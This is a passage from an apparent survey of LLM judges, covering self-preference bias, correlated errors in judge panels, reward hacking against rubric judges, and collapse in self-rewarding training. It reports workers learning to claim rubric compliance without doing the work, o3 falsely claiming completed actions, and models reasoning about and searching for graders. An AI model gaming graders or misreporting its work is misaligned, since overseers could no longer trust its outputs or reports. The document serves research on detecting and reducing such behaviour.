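The consequences were more serious in some security tests. In one, comments planted in a project led the worker to write insecure code, and the judge was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as the judge's own work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large drops in the risk rating were 5 to 10 times as common as large rises.

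Khullar and colleagues tested short exchanges but not conversations with many turns, so the bias could be stronger or weaker when a worker reviews its own program after four hours.

### Telling the judge who wrote the work

Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias came much more from placing an insecure patch in the judge's own turn than from telling the judge who wrote it. In a fresh context, the researchers told judges that they had written the patch themselves, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. A judge's average ratings in the three cases were typically within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale.

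*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labels did affect judges' ratings. To remove writing style from the comparison, the team had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the team found no general self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

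The team then labelled each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. The selection's actual source had no significant effect.

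The studies of labels differ in what the judges graded and what the labels told them:

| Study | Work graded | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Pairs of news summaries | True or swapped authors | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed the label on one of two datasets; Llama 2 did not clearly respond |
| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure code patches | Own, another model's or none | Usually within 0.5 points out of 10 |
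| Chae and colleagues | Selections of story elements | Own or another model's | 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | Own or another model's | 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight medical answers | Real model names | Self-preference fell by 0.09 places |

Khullar's and Chae's results conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and 0.5 points out of 10 is about 5%. Chae and colleagues had enough ratings to detect a small average shift, while Khullar and colleagues were comparing labels with a much stronger effect.

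Self-preference probably also depends on the kind of work being graded, since a judge can point to a security hole no matter who wrote the code, but there is no correct score for a story's originality. Labelling the research proposals as the judge's own raised their scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered them for feasibility.

Real model names add another complication because a judge may associate a name with a good or bad reputation, or may fail to identify its own. Chae and colleagues avoided this by not naming any models.

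### Changing the context, the prompt or the judge

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to have the judge work in a fresh context. In the code test, this restored GPT-5's AUROC to 0.99. It takes somewhat more computation than a follow-up question because the judge has to process the work again. Anthropic also found that agents tend to praise their own work, which is another reason to keep the judge separate from the worker. But many of the judges in the medical and rubric studies still showed self-preference, even though they worked in fresh contexts.

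Hiding the author's name prevents labels from influencing judges, but it did not reduce self-preference in the medical study. Self-preference was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as their style or reasoning.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this after their correction. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent reduction in self-attribution bias. On IFEval, a small amount of reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56, though the confidence intervals for the two ratios overlap. If the rise is real, reasoning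 may have removed more errors from Claude's judgments of other models' work than from its judgments of its own.

Splitting the decision into parts may reduce self-preference. In the study of equally good answers, the judge compared two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, and the answer that won most of these comparisons won overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the models with the strongest biases. The new method also compared answers directly instead of scoring each one separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from splitting the decision.

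Using another model as the judge is a more direct solution, but that model should come from a different family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B was 9 times as likely to pass a failure in GPT-5's code as in code by unrelated models, compared with 6 times for its own code. GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass a failure in GPT-oss-120B's code as in code by unrelated models. A cheaper model from the same developer may therefore be a poor choice for checking a stronger one.

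The new judge also has to be accurate. Gemma 3 27B passed 51% of the failures in unrelated models' code, so replacing GPT-5 with Gemma as the judge would probably make the grading of GPT-5's code less accurate, even though Gemma is more impartial.

Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on large sets of benchmark questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although according to the paper there was no known publicly stated direct link between them. This is an extreme case, but more accurate models generally had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. A strong judge from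 another company may therefore miss some of the same faults as a strong worker.

### Why a panel of judges gains less than expected

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong, but it doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake.

Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a panel of three is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or when all three are:

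3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel has cut the error rate from 20% to about 10%. Now suppose all the judges give the same verdict on some share of the work and err independently on the rest. In this simple model, that share equals the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

| Correlation between errors | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
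|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.21 | 20% | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| 0.39 | 20% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 19.5% | 19.1% |

With a correlation of 0.39, the error rate can't fall below 7.8%, however many judges the developer adds. A standard formula expresses the same limit as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

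effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, so they were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

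Asking one judge several times is even less useful. Yang and colleagues audited eight judges and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model on LLMBar, and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for those that accounted for the correlation. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

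A panel can still reduce self-preference, because the judge that favours its own work has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from five model families. On GPT-5's LiveCodeBench solutions, the self-preference ratio fell from 20.2 for GPT-5 alone to 4.2 for the panel. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

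A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose the same wrong answer. The models were answering questions rather than judging work, but a panel of judges that includes weaker models could have the same problem.

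Judges' errors may overlap less when strong judges apply clear criteria. For example, the three leading judges that Peng and colleagues tested made most of their mistakes on different items. Before paying for a panel of judges, developers can measure the overlap on work that people have already labelled. They can also have a person review cases where the judges disagree, but this won't catch a fault that every judge misses.

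## What happens when an agent is trained against a judge

A worker trained against a judge can learn to benefit from the judge's blind spots without detecting them. Most of the controlled experiments on this problem train small models to answer medical or science questions. They show in detail how a worker learns to exploit a judge, but applying their findings to agents that work for hours requires other evidence.

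### The training loop

The rubric experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The worker writes several answers to the same question, typically 8 or 16. The judge reads each answer and marks every criterion in the rubric as met or not met. The reward is:

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

Suppose the question is how the pH of water depends on temperature. The rubric gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for explaining that the underlying reaction absorbs heat, and 4 for advising readers to report the temperature along with the pH. An answer that meets the first two criteria earns 19 of the 23 points, for a reward of 0.83.

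The algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training adjusts the worker's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The worker then writes new answers, and the process repeats for hundreds of steps.

A judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount does little harm here, because subtracting the group average removes the excess. Overscoring becomes dangerous when the amount depends on what the answer contains.

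### Why training can raise the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the credit a judge gives for features that don't improve the answer, such as extra length or self-praise. Noise is random variation from one grading to the next. Suppose one answer has a true quality of 0.7 and gains nothing from bias, while another has a true quality of 0.6 and gains 0.2. On average, the judge gives the better answer 0.7 and the worse one 0.8. Noise sometimes reverses this order but favours neither answer in the long run, whereas the bias favours the worse answer in every grading, so its effect accumulates.

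The algorithm uses only the total reward, so a gain of 0.1 from bias counts as much as a gain of 0.1 from quality. Early in training, the worker may have many easy improvements to make. Once those run out, bias can become the easier source of reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as the stage at which average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023, first released in 2022). They studied reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and return a score. Collecting enough human labels to track true quality throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of humans. It labelled the data for training a second reward model, the proxy, and they then optimised a language model against the proxy. The gold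 score rose at first and then declined, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

Their formula for the change in the gold score is:

gold score gained = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The gain peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the original model, where the trained model would be no better than the original.

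*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

### The same pattern with rubric judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall with judges that score against a rubric. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the worker on questions from a separate benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge, a stronger judge that takes no part in training and is used to check whether a rising score reflects better work.

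For the largest worker, with 8 billion parameters, both scores on the medical benchmark rose until about step 240. The gold score then declined from a peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A developer who watched only the training reward, which averaged 95% or more late in both runs, would not have noticed either decline.

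The gold judge can also be wrong. A fixed bias would only shift its whole curve up or down, but errors that grow as the worker's style changes could make the curve fall while the other judge's rose. The team therefore also examined the worker's answers and the criteria that GPT-4o mini wrongly credited, and found signs of template-like shortcuts in both.

### Judging errors and gaps in the rubric

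An agent can exploit mistakes in how the judge applies the rubric or gaps in the rubric itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these separately. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers against the same rubrics.

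To measure judging errors, the team looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

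By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini, most of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member thought the worker had met. Workers with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise.

The two judges were much closer in an ordinary accuracy test on a separate set of expert-graded medical answers, where GPT-4o mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2. Judges that differ by only a few points on fixed answers can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they remain when a model is trained against them. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 on the same test, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the credit the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may have been deserved.

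The judges made three kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion (36% of mistakes), credited something the answer implied but never stated (35%), or accepted a related idea in place of the required one (29%). These proportions barely changed during training or between the two judges, although GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge. Training mostly produced more of the same mistakes, including accepting partial evidence, which Peng and colleagues also found in judges of agent work.

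The gaps in the rubric caused a different problem. The panel compared the answers of the medical worker trained with the stronger judge to those of the original model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

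| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including particular statements. Criteria such as listing at least three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

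During training, the worker's answers became denser, and their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They contained more factual claims, including more false ones. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, longer ones met more presence criteria but no more of the others.

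These are correlations, and the team didn't retrain the worker with a more balanced rubric. Results on HealthBench are consistent with the explanation, since its rubrics give 22.5% of the weight to avoiding faults and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points there.

The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either, because the panel was instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Those instructions probably explain some of the preference for the original model, and the panel consisted of models rather than doctors. Still, the same three models reversed their preference when they used the rubric, so the rubric was missing qualities that they could recognise when asked.

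A rubric for the music program that gives points for a record button, a mixer and an effects panel would likewise encourage the worker to add controls, with little penalty if they make the program harder to use.

### Planting a bias to see when the worker finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the worker starts exploiting them. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known bias. One judge scored the answer normally, and a second added 0.5 to the reward whenever the answer had one chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific format. The researchers tested each bias on both instruction-following and medical tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter worker.

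Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and the timing depended on whether the feature initially accompanied good work. To measure this, the team compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers. On the instruction-following tasks, the results were:

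| Feature the judge favoured | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A specific format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

A feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as the worker improves, so the worker has more chances to earn the bonus. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that a short training run can end before a serious bias has any visible effect.

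Self-praise took the longest to appear on these tasks but did the most harm. On an instruction-following benchmark, the worker scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without an added bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. The corresponding scores on HealthBench were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

Because the researchers knew roughly when hacking began in each run, they could also test ways to detect it. Their detector is an agent that can search the training logs, which contain the step, prompt, answer and score, and run calculations. It has to name the step where hacking began and cite evidence, and the researchers compare its answer with the known onset. In ordinary training, such a detector would have to work without the separate clean and biased scores that show the onset here.

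The added bonus was large and easy to earn, so the experiment doesn't show how often real judges have such exploitable biases. But one of the planted biases, self-praise, also appeared in a run where nobody had added it.

### Learning to claim that the answer meets the rubric

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first trained a small Qwen2.5 model to imitate answers from a larger model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. It then trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The small model increasingly earned high scores by asserting that its answers met the rubric.

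One question asked for the derivation of a probability distribution in physics. The worker wrote that the formula "is derived", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks for claiming to provide the derivation. Another worker, whose initial training was different, supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 answers, or 75.2%. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and instructed it to ignore unsupported claims and quote the text that met each content criterion. The average score across all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A further check removed credit if a quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for the content, and lowered the average to 0.404.

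The same judge could therefore recognise most of the empty answers when it had to look for evidence. Its original instructions asked only for a true or false verdict on each criterion and forbade explanations. The regrading added both the warning and the requirement to quote, so it can't show which mattered more.

The inflated scores also made further training less useful. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric gave the algorithm no basis for favoring a real derivation over an empty claim.

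In another run, the larger model had instructions to write a complete answer but not to maximise its score. The worker then learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effect on performance, but did neither itself. The judge gave the outline full marks. Regrading lowered the average score in this run from 0.677 to 0.362.

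The worker's earlier training made a large difference. In the alternative method, the worker wrote its own answers, and the larger model, which could see the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next word. After reinforcement learning with the same judge, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of this worker's answers, and regrading lowered its average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suggest that imitating complete answers taught the first worker to make some claims of compliance, which the judge then rewarded. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the comparison shows that the same weakness in a judge can lead to different amounts of hacking in different workers.

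### From false claims in answers to false reports by agents

A worker that claims to have supplied a derivation, like an agent that claims to have run a test, can earn a reward for work it hasn't done if the judge can't check the claim or doesn't try.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3, an earlier reasoning model, sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or said that it had completed tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI suggests this may be because models can learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, cheat or "trick" fallible graders, since successful attempts earn a high reward.

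For GPT-5, OpenAI created tasks that the model could not fully complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks lacked necessary network access, some tools returned errors, and some requests referred to missing images. The share of responses classified as deceptive was much lower than for o3:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
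| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These results fit the explanation, but OpenAI changed much more between the two models than the reward for honesty. The problem also continued in new forms. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking added a test for using a calculator tool to avoid citations, a deceptive behaviour found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

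*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) provides more direct evidence from versions of o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. Later versions reasoned more about how a task would be graded or monitored. In an impossible coding task, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Later versions also searched more often for a grader they assumed was in their environment.

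A model can think about grading without grading determining what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether grading influenced a model's behaviour by changing what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of each saved version of the model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed the two preferences.

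grader gap = rate of compact loops when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority prefers them

If the first copy used compact loops in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero. The gap grew from early to late versions of o3. When the experiment set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and close to zero.

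The team also varied whether the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task at any cost. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. In another, it had to choose between falsifying a regulatory report and accepting a penalty. Beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early version's honesty but a large difference to the late version's.

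To check the measure, they applied it to a version of GPT-oss-120B that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

The argument that judges cause false reports therefore has several steps, with different levels of support.

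| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Model judges contribute to the reward in the training of leading models | Shown for some recent OpenAI models |
| Training against a judge can teach a worker to make false claims of compliance | Shown for written answers to science questions |
| Reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks graders reward | Shown for one training run of o3 |
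| Beliefs about the grader can affect honesty in agent tasks | Shown in two tests on the same run |
| Rewarding admissions of failure reduces false claims | Supported by the comparison of o3 and GPT-5, but other changes could have contributed |
| Mistaken rewards caused o3's false claims about its actions | Inferred |
| The same cause explains overclaiming by current agents | Inferred |

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* provides the evidence for the first row. It describes language models that read transcripts and produce scores used in the reward. To establish the last two rows, a developer would have to train otherwise identical agents with judges that differ in how well they check claims, then compare the agents' final reports.

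Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed very little successful reward hacking in o3's training environments, even as the model reasoned more about grading. They may have missed some hacks, but the increase in reasoning about grading doesn't prove that o3 was regularly earning reward by hacking.

### Reducing reward hacking

The remedies address different parts of the problem, and the studies measured them in different ways, so their effects aren't directly comparable.

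| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge | Final exploitation rate on medical questions about 20% or less, instead of 65% | A more expensive judge for every answer |
| Random omission of criteria | Late gold score up to 7 points higher | No extra judge calls |
| Repair of rubrics before training | 77.1% accuracy in choosing the better answer, against 74.0% for the best alternative | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per question |
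| Required evidence | Average score corrected from 0.83 to 0.42 | Longer judge output and a program to check quotations |
| Gold judge for stopping | Could have avoided a 21.5-point fall in one run | About 20 times the price per input token, but only for periodic tests |

A stronger judge reduces judging errors but can't penalise faults missing from the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the seven-point scale. On science questions, it cut the decline from 1.65 to 0.31. The trained models still did worse than the originals when the panel judged without the rubric.

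**Randomly omitting criteria** makes any single shortcut less reliable. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes exploiting a rubric as a form of overfitting, where the worker adapts too closely to one fixed version of the criteria. To counter this, Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. The judge scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

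Several criteria may reward the same shortcut. If three of them do and each has a 50% chance of being omitted, all three are omitted together only 12.5% of the time. A variant of the method groups similar criteria and omits them together, which raises that chance to 50%. The variant improved the gold score further at the same omission rate.

Omitting about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter worker's gold score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science benchmark. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were used. For the smallest worker, omitting half of the medical criteria did not improve the score.

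**Repairing the rubric** closes gaps before the worker can find them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. A separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric, and the system checks that the bad answer now loses points. For example, if a rubric requires only the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. The repaired rubric also requires the correct continent.

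The repaired rubrics gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings. This is evidence of better rewards, though it doesn't directly measure how long a worker can train before its score and the quality of its work diverge. Each question's rubric needs repairing only once, whereas a stronger judge costs more to run at every step.

**Requiring evidence** clearly affects grading, but the regrading experiment added this requirement only after the worker had learned to make false claims. The experiment doesn't show what the worker would have learned if grading had required quotations from the start. For an agent, a quotation from the final report would also be weak evidence, because the report may overstate what the agent did.

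Developers can use **a gold judge** to decide when to stop training. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' science run, the worker's gold score peaked at 67.5% without omission, while the late average with omission was 57.4%. Saving the worker at its peak would therefore have helped more than continuing to train it with random omission. The gold judge has to stay out of the reward, or the worker could learn to exploit it too.

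Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a way to tell when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They had the worker write answers with the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the worker learns to write the same way without the rubric. In the runs with the weaker judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving.

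In the medical runs with GPT-4o mini, stopping at that point lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training judge's score was highest. However, this signal measures how well the worker has learned the rubric, so it can't detect whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong things. A developer would still need people or a gold judge to assess some of the work without the rubric.

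## What happens when a model's own grade is rewarded

When one model both does the work and grades it, every update to its weights can also change how it grades. Its score can then rise because the work improves or because the grading gets looser. A separate judge's grading standards stay the same while the worker trains, even if the worker finds gaps in them.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and marks its own answers:

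| | Correct answers | Correct answers it passes | Wrong answers it passes | Its own score | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 90% |
| After better work | 80 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 95% |
| After looser grading | 60 | 60 | 25 | 85 | 75% |

The model's own score is 85 in both of the lower rows, so a developer needs the correct answers to tell the two rows apart. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the measure in the last column self-reward fidelity, which is the share of a model's verdicts on its own current answers that match a trusted grader's.

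As with a separate judge, looser grading does harm only if it changes which of the model's answers score highest. A model's general preference for its own work therefore matters less here than when it compares that work with another model's.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), using Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading, chosen because their scores agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. Training made the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and less likely to produce the lowest-scoring one. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

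The model improved at both answering and grading. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of self-rewarding and to 20.4% after two. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. However, most of the improvement in its grading came from the initial grading examples, which people provided and which had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

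The gains were smaller in mathematics, code and reasoning, and accuracy on a set of elementary math problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. The average answer also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to rate longer answers higher. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later models' answers, so length bias in GPT-4 probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The team stopped after the second round and left open whether reward hacking would appear later.

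Zhu and colleagues tested how accurate the grading has to be for the loop to work. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions, with GPT-5 as the trusted grader, and reversed some of the model's verdicts. With its verdicts unaltered, the model had a fidelity of 84.8%, and its answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. At a fidelity of 80.6%, it gained only 0.3 points, and at 72.1% it lost 13.3 points. At 17.0%, answer quality fell to 11.6%. The threshold differed for a smaller Llama model, so 80% isn't a general minimum.

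They also separated the harm caused by wrong verdicts from the harm caused by a changing grader. After two copies of the model received the same first update, one continued to grade itself and a frozen judge graded the other.

| Initial fidelity | Further fall in quality, model grades itself | Further fall in quality, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

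The wrong verdicts did much less damage when the judge was frozen. Three rounds are too few to show whether the worker would eventually learn to exploit that judge, as workers did in the longer runs against separate judges.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A model can also grade itself without writing a verdict. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answer each math problem 32 times. They treated its most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched it. The most common answer is a reasonable guess at first because it is right more often than a single attempt.

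At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on separate test problems as it was before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it improved for about 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving. As the self-graded model's accuracy fell, its training reward jumped. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

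A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, because all 32 of its attempts agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. On one question about preparing a sugar solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but gave 0 as its final answer to both and received the maximum reward.

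He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe how this kind of training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If training carried one update as far as it could go, the new share would be:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move in the same direction but not as far. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so training reinforces a wrong majority answer as quickly as a correct one.

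The team compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, and all five eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the product of the word probabilities favoured very short answers, while two rewards for low uncertainty led to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When the team trained a model on 25 problems one at a time with one of the confidence rewards, its answers changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

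Training a model on wrong answers can still help it solve other problems. In another of the team's experiments, a model trained on problems it mostly got wrong began to solve two others correctly. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) investigates why majority votes can sometimes replace real checking, and describes when such training works as an open question.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

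- **Stopping early:** Known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to identify roughly when performance peaked.
- **Fixing the labels:** Majority answers from the original model, recorded before training, gave similar gains and kept training stable. As with the frozen judge, the grading no longer changed with the worker.
- **Using easier problems:** Training on the third of problems where the model agreed with itself most often delayed reward hacking considerably.

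Very small problem sets also seem to be safe. On 30 competition problems, the model settled on one answer to each and then had little left to learn, so its accuracy held. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that safeguards against a wrong majority reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards honest self-assessment

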